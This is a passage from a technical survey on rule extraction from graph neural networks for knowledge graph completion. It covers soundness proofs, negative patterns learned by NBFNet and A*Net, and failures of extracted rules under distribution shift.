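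The algorithm starts with the input channels, which are all increasing, and works through the layers. A positive weight on an increasing channel pushes the next value up, and so does a negative weight on a decreasing channel. A channel is increasing if all the influences on it push up, and decreasing if they all push down.

A sum over neighbours can rise even when each neighbour's value in the channel can only fall, because a new fact may add another neighbour. Any non-zero weight on such a sum therefore makes the next channel undetermined.

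A simpler test is whether a channel is safe, meaning that no path of non-zero weights leading to it contains a negative weight. Every safe channel is increasing or stable, but some increasing channels are not safe. Suppose a hidden channel K is 1 for a node without C-neighbours and 0 otherwise, and the score for H includes −0.5 · K. When a node gains its first C-neighbour, K falls to 0 and the score for H rises by 0.5. H is not safe, because the path from C through K contains two negative weights, but together those weights raise the score.

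The soundness check for monotonic networks works unchanged for safe, increasing and stable output channels. But because all inputs are increasing, a channel can be stable only if no input affects it. Its value is then the same for every node in every graph, so the network predicts the corresponding fact either always or never. In the restricted networks for the standard benchmark FB15K-237 v1, 69% of the output channels were stable.

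### Why an unbounded channel has no sound rule

An output channel is unbounded if additional facts can lower its value without limit. This is true of H in the version of the small network that gives a node 0.5 for property A and 0.3 for each B-neighbour, subtracts 0.3 for each C-neighbour, and predicts H when the score is at least 1. No rule with head H is sound for this network, however long its body is. If the rule's body is turned into a dataset, with a different constant for each variable, the network gives the relevant node some score s. Adding d new C-neighbours changes the score to s − 0.3d, which is below 1 for a large enough d. The network then doesn't predict H, but the rule still derives it because its body still matches.

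With two layers, the added facts work through an intermediate node. Morris and colleagues start with a vector y₀ of zeros and ones, which describes the properties of a new node, and choose two edge colours, c and d. They then compute:

y₁ = ReLU( U₁ᶜ · y₀ )

z = U₂ᵈ · y₁

Here U₁ᶜ and U₂ᵈ hold the first and second layer's weights for neighbours along those colours. An output channel is unbounded if z is negative in that channel for at least one choice of y₀, c and d.

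Suppose a hidden channel K has a bias of −1 and adds 0.2 for each neighbour with property C. The second layer then subtracts 0.1 times each neighbour's K-value from the score for H. For a new node with property C, y₁ is 0.2 in channel K and z is −0.02 in channel H, so H is unbounded.

To build the counterexample, take a node a that scores 1.1, give it a new neighbour b without any properties, and give b a number n of new C-neighbours. Once n is at least 5, the K-value of b is 0.2n − 1. The score of a is then

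1.1 − 0.1 · (0.2n − 1) = 1.2 − 0.02n

With 11 new C-neighbours, the score is 0.98 and the network no longer predicts H. The bias is fixed, so it delays the effect but cannot prevent it as the contribution of the new nodes keeps growing. For deeper networks, the proof uses a longer chain of intermediate nodes and repeats this argument for each layer.

The theorem requires ReLU in every layer except possibly the last. The last layer's activation function must be able to output values below the threshold, because otherwise the network would predict every fact and every rule would be sound.

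Trying every vector and every sequence of colours takes too long for real networks, so the researchers tried 1,000 random combinations. A single negative result proves that a channel is unbounded, but a channel with no negative results could still be unbounded. This uncertainty rarely mattered, because almost every channel was found to be unbounded, increasing or stable.

### High accuracy without a sound rule

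All output channels of the unrestricted R-GCNs were unbounded, so none of these networks had any sound rules. The table shows the results for datasets with purely monotonic rules.

| Dataset | Accuracy, R-GCN | Planted rules sound, R-GCN | Accuracy, restricted | Planted rules sound, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN-hier | 98.87% | 0% | 98.75% | 100% |
| WN-sym | 98.95% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
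| WN-superhier | 99.66% | 0% | 99.67% | 98% |
| FB-hier | 92.21% | 0% | 97.47% | 54.05% |
| FB-sym | 94.03% | 0% | 98.11% | 91.4% |
| FB-superhier | 98.87% | 0% | 99.67% | 51.9% |

On WN-superhier, the two kinds of network were almost equally accurate, but 98% of the planted rules were sound for one and none were sound for the other. Accuracy on the test facts therefore cannot show whether a network follows a rule on all graphs. Morris and colleagues conclude that their results cast doubt on using accuracy to evaluate knowledge graph completion.

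On FB-superhier, the restricted network had the same accuracy as on WN-superhier, yet almost half of the planted rules were unsound. Negative weights cannot be the cause, because this network has none.

For a hierarchy rule, the soundness check uses a graph with a single fact, such as R(a, b), or R(a, a) if both variables stand for the same entity. In the real graph, entities usually have other facts, and a monotonic network may need some of these before its score for S(a, b) reaches the threshold. It can therefore predict S(a, b) correctly in the real graph but miss it in the single-fact graph. The share of sound rules also counts each planted rule equally, while a rule with few conclusions hardly affects accuracy.

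In later work on scoring functions (2025), Morris and colleagues trained monotonic max networks on WN-hier and WN-sym, with mixed results. With three of the four scoring functions, the restriction to monotonic max networks lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 percentage points. Between 52% and 60% of the planted hierarchy rules and between 80% and 92% of the symmetry rules were sound. With the fourth scoring function, NAM, accuracy fell by about 24 points on both datasets.

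With DistMult, 88% of the symmetry rules were sound. DistMult gives R(a, b) and R(b, a) the same score, but a symmetry rule is sound only if that score also reaches the threshold. For the other 12% of the rules, the model does not even predict R(a, b) when R(a, b) is the only fact in the graph.

### The cost of rules with exceptions

The restricted networks did much worse when some of the planted rules had exceptions. Morris and colleagues tested this by combining these non-monotonic rules with ordinary hierarchy rules in WN-hier_nmhier and with cup rules in WN-cup_nmhier. They made the false test facts for WN-hier_nmhier from cases where an exception applied, so a network that ignored the exceptions would score lower.

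They also tried a compromise between the two kinds of training. After each pass through the training data, they set the smallest weights to zero until more than a chosen share of the output channels was increasing or stable. The last column for each dataset gives the share of planted monotonic rules that were sound.

| Training | WN-hier_nmhier, accuracy | Sound | WN-cup_nmhier, accuracy | Sound |
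|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 89.0% | 0% | 83.32% | 0% |
| More than 0% of channels | 79.48% | 0% | 77.22% | 0% |
| More than 25% of channels | 71.13% | 8% | 71.16% | 10% |
| More than 50% of channels | 69.59% | 30% | 66.8% | 34% |
| No negative weights | 66.87% | 52% | 62.74% | 50% |

Each step towards monotonic behaviour lowered the accuracy, and even the strictest training made only about half of the planted monotonic rules sound. The first step, which required just over 0% of channels to behave monotonically, lowered accuracy on WN-hier_nmhier by almost ten points without making any planted rule sound. This may be partly because the procedure removes small weights throughout the network, including weights that other channels depend on.

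On WN-cup_nmhier, the restricted network found 85% of the true facts, but only 59% of the facts it accepted were true. Morris and colleagues infer that it had learned the rules without their exceptions. In the example about courses, it would predict that everyone who has booked a course attends it, even after a cancellation.

Morris and Horrocks found a similar loss with mean aggregation, where removing negative weights lowered accuracy on WN-hier_nmhier from 86.2% to 71.6%. All these studies share a first author, so they are not independent replications.

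The trade-off between sound rules and accuracy does not appear on every dataset. It depends on whether the correct predictions require exceptions. On the standard benchmark NELL-995 v1, stricter training increased both the number of sound rules and the accuracy, from 60.4% for the unrestricted network to 91.9% for the network without negative weights.

### How large are the counterexamples?

Even with no sound rule, R-GCN recognised 99.63% of the true test facts on WN-superhier. Most of these facts were conclusions of the planted rules, so on ordinary graphs the model nearly always predicted what the rules derive.

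The proof that an unbounded channel has no sound rule guarantees a counterexample but does not limit its size. Suppose the small network subtracted 0.001 for each C-neighbour instead of 0.3. A node with A and two B-neighbours would score 1.1, and it would take 101 C-neighbours instead of one to remove the prediction. The theorem applies equally to both networks, but a user who never sees a node with more than 20 neighbours could rely on the two-neighbour rule for the modified network and not for the original.

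The theorem applies even to the rule R(x, y) → R(x, y). If the channel for R is unbounded, adding enough facts makes the network stop predicting a fact already in its input. Few people would conclude from this that the network had learned nothing about R.

Almost any network with unrestricted weights would probably fail in the same way. If the signs of the weights were random, roughly half of the 1,000 trials would give a negative result for a given channel, and a single negative result is enough. An untrained network would therefore very likely have no sound rules either. The finding is strong evidence that unrestricted R-GCNs lack a guarantee, but weak evidence about what they learn from data.

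Some of the counterexample graphs may not correspond to any knowledge graph. The theorem allows any graph as the network's input, but in link prediction an encoding program produces the graph and joins only nodes that share an entity. For instance, the node for (a, b) can have only one reversed pair, (b, a), whatever facts the knowledge graph contains.

A network can evidently get every symmetric fact in a test right without having a sound symmetry rule. On WN-sym, Morris and Horrocks found that their mean networks without negative weights had an accuracy of 100% but an average of only 0.4 sound monotonic rules. They attribute the low number to the narrow form of the rules that can be sound for mean networks, which excludes useful symmetry rules.

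The counterexamples still matter. Knowledge graphs contain hubs, such as countries linked to thousands of people, so a hundred additional neighbours is plausible. Someone could also add facts deliberately to suppress a prediction. To judge either risk, researchers would need to measure how many added facts it takes to cancel typical predictions.

Morris and colleagues list "relaxed definitions of soundness" among their aims for future work, along with rule extraction for non-monotonic logics. One possible relaxation would require a rule to hold only on a restricted class of graphs. With the weight of −0.001, the two-neighbour rule holds on every graph in which no node has more than 100 C-neighbours. This guarantee is weaker than soundness, but it covers far more graphs than a test sample, and users know when they can rely on the rule.

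### Ranking an answer first by ruling out the others

Some networks change their predictions when a single fact is added. *A\*Net and NBFNet Learn Negative Patterns on Knowledge Graphs* (Betz, Stelzner and colleagues, 2024) investigates why the two GNNs rank answers better than rules do on common benchmarks.

*Neural Bellman-Ford Networks* (2021) introduced NBFNet, and A\*Net is its successor. Both answer queries such as follows(?, anna), meaning "Who follows Anna?" They start with a non-zero vector at the entity named in the query and zeros everywhere else. They then pass messages along the edges and score every other entity by its final vector. They learn vectors for relations but not for individual entities.

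Betz and colleagues compared them with rules from AnyBURL, a program that samples paths in a knowledge graph and generalises them into rules. A formula then combines the rules that support an answer:

p = σ( w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₀ )

Here xⱼ is 1 if rule j supports the answer and 0 otherwise, the weights are learned from the data, and σ is the sigmoid function. AnyBURL derives its rules from the data, so they do not describe what NBFNet or A\*Net computes. The comparison can only reveal patterns the networks use that the rules don't capture.

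The first test used a small artificial graph called zoo, in which 100 students walk in a ring, each following the next, and every student visits the zoo. The researchers removed one fact, that Bobby follows Anna, and had the models predict who follows Anna.

No positive rule can single out Bobby, because everything known about him is also true of the other students. The only difference is that every other student already follows someone. In this graph, nobody follows two people, so all the others can be ruled out:

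follows(x, z) → not follows(x, y), for any y other than z

NBFNet ranked the correct answer first in all ten training runs. The mined rules and ComplEx, a model that learns a vector for each entity, ranked it no better than chance. When Betz and colleagues changed the graph so that Bobby followed a different student and retrained the networks, their performance dropped sharply.

This supports the idea that the networks give lower scores to everyone who already follows somebody. They could learn this from training, which includes false facts made by swapping entities. The networks can also use existing facts when answering a query, since messages pass along them, whereas ComplEx does not use the graph then.

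### A training setting that reverses the answer

Another artificial graph, uni, has an obvious positive pattern. Students ask a professor questions, and the professor answers them. Anna has asked a question, but Bernd has not. The models must predict which of them received an answer. In the rest of the graph, everyone who asked a question got an answer, so the evidence favours Anna.

All the models ranked Anna first until the researchers turned on a setting called remove-one-hop. This setting hides all other direct links between two entities whenever the network is trained to predict a fact about them. *Neural Bellman-Ford Networks* explains that hiding such links is meant to make the network use longer paths and prevent overfitting.

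The table shows mean reciprocal ranks, averaged over both directions of the query. The best possible score is 1, and a dash means the setting does not apply.

| Model | Zoo | Uni, setting off | Uni, setting on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mined rules | 0.03 | 1.00 | – |
| ComplEx | 0.02 | 1.00 | – |
| NBFNet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| A\*Net | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

With the setting on, NBFNet ranked Bernd above Anna in all ten runs and A\*Net did so in nine. During training, no correct answer had another direct link to the entity in the query. The networks apparently learned to treat such a link as a sign that an answer is wrong, so Anna's question to the professor lowered her score.

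### One added fact on WN18RR

These small artificial graphs show what a network can learn, but real data might contain easier patterns, so Betz and colleagues looked for the same behaviour on WN18RR. NBFNet and A\*Net both scored 0.551 there, compared with 0.504 for the mined rules.

Much of the difference came from queries such as hypernym(?, colour). The relation hypernym links a word to a more general one, as in hypernym(red, colour). In this dataset each word has at most one hypernym, just as each student in the zoo graph follows only one other, so a model can rule out every word that already has a hypernym. On these queries NBFNet scored 0.274 and the rules only 0.129. If the rules had matched NBFNet on these queries alone, their overall score would have risen to 0.533, closing more than 60% of the gap.

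To test whether the networks used this pattern, the researchers changed the graph without retraining the networks. For each of the 1,251 hypernym facts in the test set, they gave the correct answer a second, random hypernym and recalculated its score. NBFNet's average score for the correct answers fell from 2.39 to −1.47, and A\*Net's fell from 3.53 to 0.64. As a control, they added a fact with a different, randomly chosen relation, which lowered the scores by less than 0.7.

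They also ran the test in reverse, deleting the hypernym fact for words that already had one and scoring each word as an answer to another hypernym query. The scores rose by 2.70 for NBFNet and 1.54 for A\*Net, compared with 0.41 and 0.10 when they deleted an unrelated fact about the same word.

The changes also affected the rankings. Adding the hypernyms reduced NBFNet's score on these queries from 0.274 to 0.088, while adding the control facts reduced it to 0.227. So the networks react to other added facts too, and the missing pattern does not account for the whole drop. But the much larger effect of a second hypernym is strong evidence that the networks use the pattern. It also shows that a GNN can behave non-monotonically on a nearly ordinary graph, without a huge number of added facts.

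Finally, Betz and colleagues added the pattern to the mined rules. They included a term in the formula that is 1 if a word already has a hypernym and 0 otherwise. The program learned a strongly negative weight for this term, as expected. They then tried a version with similar terms for all relations.

| Model | Hypernym queries | All queries |
|---|---|---|
| Mined rules | 0.129 | 0.504 |
| Rules with the hypernym term | 0.238 | 0.525 |
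| Rules with terms for all relations | 0.245 | 0.534 |
| NBFNet | 0.274 | 0.551 |
| A\*Net | 0.280 | 0.551 |

Adding one term closed almost half of the overall gap, and adding terms for all relations closed nearly two thirds. The same kind of term raised the rules' score on the zoo graph to 1.00.

### A pattern that exists only in the benchmark

On FB15K-237, the useful negative pattern comes from how its creators split the data. If a fact in the training graph links two entities, no fact in the test set links the same two. A model can therefore improve its test score by ruling out every answer that the training graph links directly to the entity in the query.

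The networks could not have learned this from the training facts alone, because entity pairs in those facts often have several links. But NBFNet and A\*Net were originally trained on this benchmark with remove-one-hop, and the uni experiment suggests that networks trained with this setting learn to penalise direct links.

Betz and colleagues tested this by adding a random direct link between the query entity and the correct answer, which should make the answer easier to find. They also tested it with a filter that removes all answers with an existing direct link, which enforces the pattern exactly.

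| Model | Original score | Link to the correct answer added | Filter applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mined rules | 0.360 | – | 0.385 |
| NBFNet, setting on | 0.416 | 0.287 | 0.417 |
| A\*Net, setting on | 0.412 | 0.256 | 0.415 |
| NBFNet, setting off | 0.371 | 0.454 | 0.415 |
| A\*Net, setting off | 0.370 | 0.406 | 0.411 |

The added link made the correct answer harder to find when the setting was on and easier to find when it was off. The filter barely changed the scores of the networks with the setting on, presumably because they already ranked directly linked answers low. It raised the scores of the other networks to almost the same level.

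Without the setting or the filter, NBFNet's lead over the rules shrinks from 0.056 to 0.011. Most of its advantage on this benchmark therefore depends on a penalty that matches how the test set was built.

### How much of the advantage the patterns explain

Betz and colleagues estimate that the negative patterns account for about half of the networks' lead over the mined rules on the two benchmarks. On FB15K-237, for example, the filter raises the rules' score by 0.025, which is 45% of the gap to NBFNet.

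The estimate measures how much each pattern helps the rules. A pattern may help the networks more or less than that, since they only tend to follow the patterns and combine them with other evidence. On FB15K-237, adding a link lowered the score by widely varying amounts, and sometimes not at all. The networks may also have learned other, untested negative patterns, including some that involve several relations or longer paths.

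Datalog rules without negation can only add reasons for a prediction, so they cannot express that a word is a poor answer because it already has a hypernym. A faithful description of NBFNet or A\*Net would need conditions such as "x has no hypernym yet". It would also need weights, because the networks lower such a word's score without excluding it.

For WN18RR, such a condition describes a real regularity in the data. The penalty for direct links on FB15K-237 is useful only because of how the benchmark's creators built the test set, and Betz and colleagues say it is unclear whether users should train with remove-one-hop. In an ordinary knowledge graph, a company's founder may well also run it, but a network with this penalty would rank the founder lower as an answer to who runs the company.

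## How extracted rules fare outside the training distribution

Researchers usually test extracted rules on graphs drawn from the same distribution as the training data. Rules that match the network on all of these graphs can still fail to match it on a graph that differs from one of them by a single fact.

### A property missing from the training graphs

Suppose the small network also has a weight of −0.2 for each neighbour with a property C:

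score(x) = 0.5 if A(x) holds, plus 0.3 for each B-neighbour, minus 0.2 for each C-neighbour

Suppose A means "is a physicist", B "has won a prize", C "has retracted a paper" and H "deserves a nomination". If the training graphs record no retractions, the last term is zero for every training node, so the network behaves like the original one on those graphs. The two rules from earlier, one requiring A and two B-neighbours and the other requiring four B-neighbours, match it everywhere in training.

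On a new graph, a physicist with two prize-winning co-authors might also have a co-author who has retracted a paper. The score falls from 1.1 to 0.9, so the network does not predict H, but the two-neighbour rule still derives it.

Nothing in the training data favours −0.2 over other values. The usual training methods adjust a weight in proportion to the input it multiplies. This input was always zero during training, so the weight may have kept its random starting value. If the weight were +0.2, the rules would make the opposite error. A node with A, one B-neighbour and one C-neighbour would score 1.0, and the network would make a prediction that neither rule derives.

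H is an unbounded channel in the network with −0.2, so no rule for H is sound on all graphs. But this counterexample doesn't need many added facts, and no test on graphs like the training graphs can find it.

### How far a perfect test score reaches

Suppose the rules agree with the network on every one of 3,000 new cases from the training distribution. If the true rate of disagreement is r, the probability of this result is (1 − r)³⁰⁰⁰, which drops below 5% once r exceeds about 0.1%. The rate is therefore at most about 0.1% with 95% confidence. For n cases without a disagreement, the bound is about 3/n.

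The calculation assumes independent cases that were not used to fit the rules. Separate molecules may qualify, but 3,000 nodes from one social network probably don't, because many of them share neighbours. Test sets are also often much smaller. BAMultiShapes has 1,000 graphs, 800 of them for training, so even a perfect result on the other 200 would give an upper bound no lower than 1.5%.

A bound can carry over to a new distribution if the two are similar enough. Let p(x) be the probability of a case x in the tested distribution and q(x) its probability in the new one. If q(x) is at most 50 · p(x) for every case, then:

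new rate = sum of q(x) over all disagreements ≤ 50 · (sum of p(x) over all disagreements) ≤ 50 · 0.1% = 5%

This is the worst case, in which the shift favours exactly the inputs where the rules fail. At a factor of 1,000, the bound reaches 100% and no longer guarantees anything. Rules with ordinary fidelity scores lose the guarantee under much smaller shifts. LogicXGNN's fidelity on Mutagenicity is about 81%, so a factor of 5.4 is enough.

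If a graph has zero probability in the training distribution but positive probability in the new one, no factor works and there is no bound. Graphs with C-neighbours are an example. In practice, it is hard to tell whether something is impossible in the training distribution or only rare. If one node in 10,000 had a C-neighbour, a sample of 3,000 nodes would have a 74% chance of containing no such node.

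### Several rule sets for the same training predictions

The two original rules are not the only ones that fit. Someone could add the condition "x has no C-neighbour" to both of them, or keep them as they are and add a third rule, R(x, y) ∧ C(y) → H(x). All three rule sets agree with the network on every training node, but they disagree on new nodes:

| New node | Score | Network | Original rules | With "no C-neighbour" | With the third rule |
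|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, two B-neighbours, one C-neighbour | 0.9 | no | H | no | H |
| no A, four B-neighbours, one C-neighbour | 1.0 | H | H | no | H |
| no A, no B-neighbour, one C-neighbour | −0.2 | no | no | no | H |

None of them is right about all three nodes. The number of candidate rule sets doubles with each property that never occurs among the neighbours in training, because the rules can either forbid that property or ignore it. Ten such properties give 1,024 rule sets with identical training predictions. A method that prefers short formulas, as GraphTrail does, would choose the original rules because of their length, not because of the network's behaviour.

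*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this problem non-identifiability and separates it from ordinary sampling error. More data from the same distribution would reduce sampling error but would not help to choose between these rule sets. To do that, researchers have to restrict which explanations they allow or query the network differently, for example by checking what it predicts for a node with a C-neighbour.

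Trained networks can differ in the same way. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Transformers, the networks behind large language models, process sequences rather than graphs. The correct strings in the training data were properly nested, and the incorrect ones had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network could classify every training string correctly either by checking the nesting or by counting brackets.

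All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on strings of this kind. The researchers then tested them on 1,000 strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in an invalid order, such as "))((". One group of networks accepted nearly all of these strings, as a rule that only compares the two counts would, and another group rejected most of them.

A third, smaller group accepted a string if it began with an opening bracket. This rule gives the wrong answer for half of the incorrect training strings, so these networks cannot have followed it on the training data. A rule that accurately described their behaviour in training would therefore not have predicted what they did elsewhere.

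Li and colleagues could partly predict which rule a network would follow by examining its internal components. Networks with components that tracked nesting errors in the training strings were more likely to reject badly nested strings later. However, the prediction relied on comparing many networks and knowing the candidate rules in advance.

The researchers also disabled these patterns to see whether the networks needed them. This lowered accuracy on familiar strings by 0.6 percentage points on average but had large effects on unfamiliar strings. For one type of component, it even made the networks follow the nesting rule more closely. Tests that intervene in a network on familiar inputs can therefore also mislead about how it works on unfamiliar ones.

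### New shapes, larger sums and longer chains

Unlike an input with a fixed list of features, a graph can contain local structures that never appeared in training. Geng and colleagues build LogicXGNN's predicates only from neighbourhoods in the training graphs. A node whose neighbourhood has a new shape satisfies none of these predicates, so it has no effect on the rules' prediction.

The decision tree assigns a class even to a graph made entirely of new shapes. Every test in the tree returns "no", so the graph gets the class at the end of that branch. In the toy example, the rule assigns a graph to class 0 if no node has degree 2. It would therefore assign a star whose centre has ten neighbours to class 0, whatever the network computes for it. Because the tree always assigns a class, its output doesn't show when a graph is unfamiliar.

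New neighbourhood shapes are fairly rare in molecules, because an atom seldom has more than four neighbours, but they are common in social networks. If a person has ten neighbours, they can be linked to each other in about 12 million structurally different ways. LogicXGNN's codes do not distinguish all of these, but no training set could include more than a small share of them.

Extracted rules can also fail on nodes with more neighbours than any training node, because small contributions add up. Suppose the original small network, without the penalty for C, also adds 0.01 for each neighbour with a very common property D. If training nodes have at most eight neighbours, D adds at most 0.08 and never changes a prediction, so the original two rules fit the training data perfectly. But a hub with 100 D-neighbours gets 1.0 from them alone, and the network predicts H even if the hub lacks A and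 has no B-neighbours.

This network has no negative weights, so both rules remain sound and the shift only makes them incomplete.

Longer chains cause errors in the opposite direction. Suppose a network answers questions about ancestors correctly for the short family trees in its training data, and someone summarises it as "an ancestor of an ancestor is an ancestor". This rule is true of families and, applied repeatedly, works for a chain of any length. But a GNN with four layers receives no information from more than four steps away, so in one run it cannot recognise an ancestor by following a chain of ten parents, and the rule does not describe the network correctly.

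An extracted rule can also fail when familiar conditions combine in new ways. If all training nodes with A have no B-neighbours, and those without A have up to five, the single rule "at least four B-neighbours" matches the small network on every training node. But a new node with A and two B-neighbours scores 1.1, and the rule misses the network's positive prediction, even though A and two B-neighbours each occurred in training.

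### Simplified transformers and their originals

The most detailed experiments on whether simplified models still match their originals when the data distribution shifts also use transformers, not graph networks. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers to predict closing brackets in strings with 20 bracket types, nested up to ten levels deep. The transformers were almost perfect on new patterns of opening and closing brackets, and about 75% accurate on strings nested more deeply than those in training.

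The researchers then simplified the vectors that the second layer uses to find the matching opening bracket. One method compressed these vectors to a few dimensions, and another replaced each with the centre of the nearest cluster. Both relied on a sample of 1,000 training strings.

With only four dimensions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns their predictions differed considerably, and the original was still almost always right, so anyone who studied only the simplified version would have underestimated how well the original generalizes. The compressed vectors seem to capture coarse features, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even, but lose finer distinctions that matter more for unfamiliar strings.

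A third method, which needed no sample, made the second layer use only the position with the highest weight instead of a weighted mixture. This version matched the original on every test except the one with deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate and so overestimated the original's accuracy.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar but less uniform pattern in larger transformers trained to complete Java code. The simplified versions agreed with the original networks less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on new Java code, but no less often on Java code with deeper nesting. The gap between Java and the other languages was largest for names that had already appeared in the same function. Simplifying one component lowered agreement on these names to 75% for Java and to as little as 61% for the other languages.

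LogicXGNN also derives its thresholds from training data and uses them to replace detailed vectors with a few categories. Its rules could therefore have the same problem, but the transformer results do not show how often or how badly.

### A formula that outperformed its graph network

One direct test uses a graph network, although it extracts a formula instead of if-then rules. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) used a simulation of the universe with 215,854 clumps of dark matter, called halos. Their network used the properties of each halo and its neighbours to predict how much matter surrounds that halo.

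A search program fitted a short formula to each part of the trained network. The combined formula adds up the contributions of all neighbours, and each contribution grows with the neighbour's mass and shrinks with its distance.

The researchers tested the formula under a distribution shift by removing the 20% of halos with the most surrounding matter and repeating the whole procedure. The extracted formula had the same form as before. The table gives the average absolute errors.

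| | Halos used for training | Excluded halos |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Extracted formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The formula remains accurate in denser regions where the network does not, which is good for an astronomer but means that the formula describes the network poorly there. Their average errors on the excluded halos differ by 0.053, so their predictions must differ by at least that much on average. Part of the difference may come from the last step, in which the researchers refitted the formula's constants to the data rather than to the network.

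No published study seems to have tested if-then rules from a trained GNN outside the training distribution. LogicXGNN's scores come from ordinary test splits. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) uses shifts, such as changes in molecular weight, to test highlighted subgraphs rather than rules. It trains a new GNN guided by these subgraphs and rates them by how well that GNN performs under the shift. This favours subgraphs that matter for the true label, whether or not the original network relied on them. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes detecting failures to generalise as a significant challenge for current interpretability methods in general.

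### When the network fails and the rules do not

On new graphs, the network may fail to generalise and make false predictions, or the rules may fail to track the network and derive predictions that differ from the network's. Measuring only the rules' accuracy cannot distinguish these two failures.

Some benchmarks for relational reasoning have test data that differ from the training data but follow known rules. CLUTRR (Sinha et al., 2019) contains puzzles about family relationships that take at most four inference steps in training and up to ten in testing. Standard GNNs do poorly on the longer puzzles, but several specialised models solve most of them by combining the relations along a single path between two people.

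*When No Paths Lead to Rome* (Das, Peñaloza and colleagues, 2025) introduced NoRA, a benchmark in which a single path between two entities is often not enough to infer how they are related. For example, John is Mary's child, lives in Rome and goes to school with Eve. In NoRA's world, anyone with a schoolmate is underage and underage children live with their parents, so Mary lives in Rome. This conclusion depends on John going to school with Eve, who is not on any path between Mary and Rome.

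The training problems need at most six inference steps and at most two such off-path facts. Separate test sets go beyond these limits. The table shows how often each model gave exactly the right set of relations after training on problems that included some ambiguous facts. EpiGNN is a GNN designed for systematic reasoning, and the Edge Transformer is a transformer adapted to relations between entities.

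| Model | Familiar difficulty | More than six steps | More steps per entity | Three or more off-path facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge Transformer | 90.0% | 49.3% | 78.5% | 3.7% |
| NBFNet | 57.6% | 53.1% | 15.3% | 0.9% |
| EpiGNN | 52.0% | 60.4% | 15.6% | 0.9% |
| R-GCN | 34.7% | 67.2% | 5.1% | 3.2% |

The correct answers come from NoRA's own rules, so these accuracies also measure how often each network agrees with those rules. If an extraction method returned exactly NoRA's rules as its description of the Edge Transformer, their fidelity would be 90% on familiar problems and 3.7% on problems with more off-path facts. The rules would still be true of the NoRA world, but a faithful rule set would have to reproduce the network's mistakes.

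The results for problems with more than six steps are harder to interpret, because R-GCN did better on them than on familiar problems. Das and colleagues generated the problems at random, and those with many steps tended to be easier in other ways. When the researchers controlled for other sources of difficulty, the Edge Transformer's accuracy fell from over 80% at four steps to between 20% and 60% at six.

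In a second version of NoRA, every test problem combines parts of training problems. The models still failed at off-path reasoning, so missing information in the training data does not explain the failure.

### Testing on deliberate shifts

Researchers could test extracted rules by fitting them without the largest molecules, for example, and then measuring how well the rules agree with the network on those molecules. This needs no correct labels, because the rules are compared with the network's outputs.

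If large molecules were used to train the network but not to extract the rules, the test measures whether the rules carry over to a kind of graph the network was trained on. If they were used for neither, the test is closer to what happens when a user applies both the network and the rules to new data. The two designs can give different results, so researchers should report which one they used.

If a rule and its network agree on 300 independently drawn large molecules, their disagreement rate on such molecules is at most 1% with 95% confidence. This bound covers only the shift to large molecules, so other shifts need their own tests. The simplified transformer that used only the top position passed every test but one, and no one could have known in advance which one it would fail.

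### Searching for counterexamples

Researchers can search for graphs on which the rules fail instead of sampling graphs. There is a precedent in work on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) described such networks by finite automata, simple machines that move between a fixed number of states and accept or reject each string.

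Their method has four steps:

1. A learning algorithm runs the network on selected strings and proposes an automaton.
2. A search compares the automaton with a coarse map of the network's internal states and looks for a string on which they differ.
3. The network classifies that string. If the automaton is wrong, the string is a counterexample and the algorithm corrects the automaton. If the map is wrong, the search refines the map.
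4. The process repeats until the search finds no more differences or runs out of time.

Every counterexample is genuine, because the network itself classified the string. But if the search finds none, the automaton may still be wrong, since the map is only an approximation.

Weiss and colleagues compared this search with random sampling on two networks that recognised balanced brackets among letters, giving each method 400 seconds. The search produced automata that matched the networks on 99.98% of the training strings and handled brackets up to eight levels deep. The automata from random sampling matched the networks on 87% and 94% of the strings and handled only two or three levels.

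The search also exposed faults in networks that looked perfect. One network recognised simple email addresses with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the search found that this network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. However, the method could not produce a good automaton for this network, and the last one it proposed had 134 states and was little better than guessing on the training strings.

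For graphs, a simple search would start with the facts in a rule's body and add one fact at a time. The body of the two-neighbour rule contains A(a), R(a, b), B(b), R(a, c) and B(c). With the predicates A, B, C, H and R, 16 other facts about the same three constants are possible. In the network with a weight of −0.2, adding C(b) or C(c) lowers the score to 0.9, which refutes the rule for that network. The search would need at most 16 runs of the network to find this failure, which no sample from the training distribution contains.

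Finding larger counterexamples requires a better search. *Project Auto-World* (2026) uses a large language model to write short programs that build graphs fact by fact. The system keeps the programs that produce graphs for which an Edge Transformer assigns the lowest confidence to a correct answer, and the language model tries to improve them. All the graphs have at most eight entities, so size alone does not explain their difficulty.

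The search found failures that known measures of difficulty only partly explained. In one example with five entities, the solution depends on an off-path fact that the model must first infer. NoRA's measure counts only the off-path facts stated in the problem, so its count for this example is zero.

Retraining only partly helped. A network trained on problems from 13 sources, and then on problems from a further search, solved 86% to 87% of the problems from four ordinary searches, but only 57% of those from a coding agent that could run experiments and learn from earlier rounds. Networks trained on problems from only one of the four ordinary searches solved 3% to 4% of the agent's problems.

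*Project Auto-World* compares the network with known rules, but its search could also use extracted rules. It would then look for graphs on which the rules derive a fact that the network rejects. To find predictions that the rules miss, it would have to look for graphs on which the network predicts a fact with high confidence but the rules do not derive it.

### Limiting the claim to certain graphs

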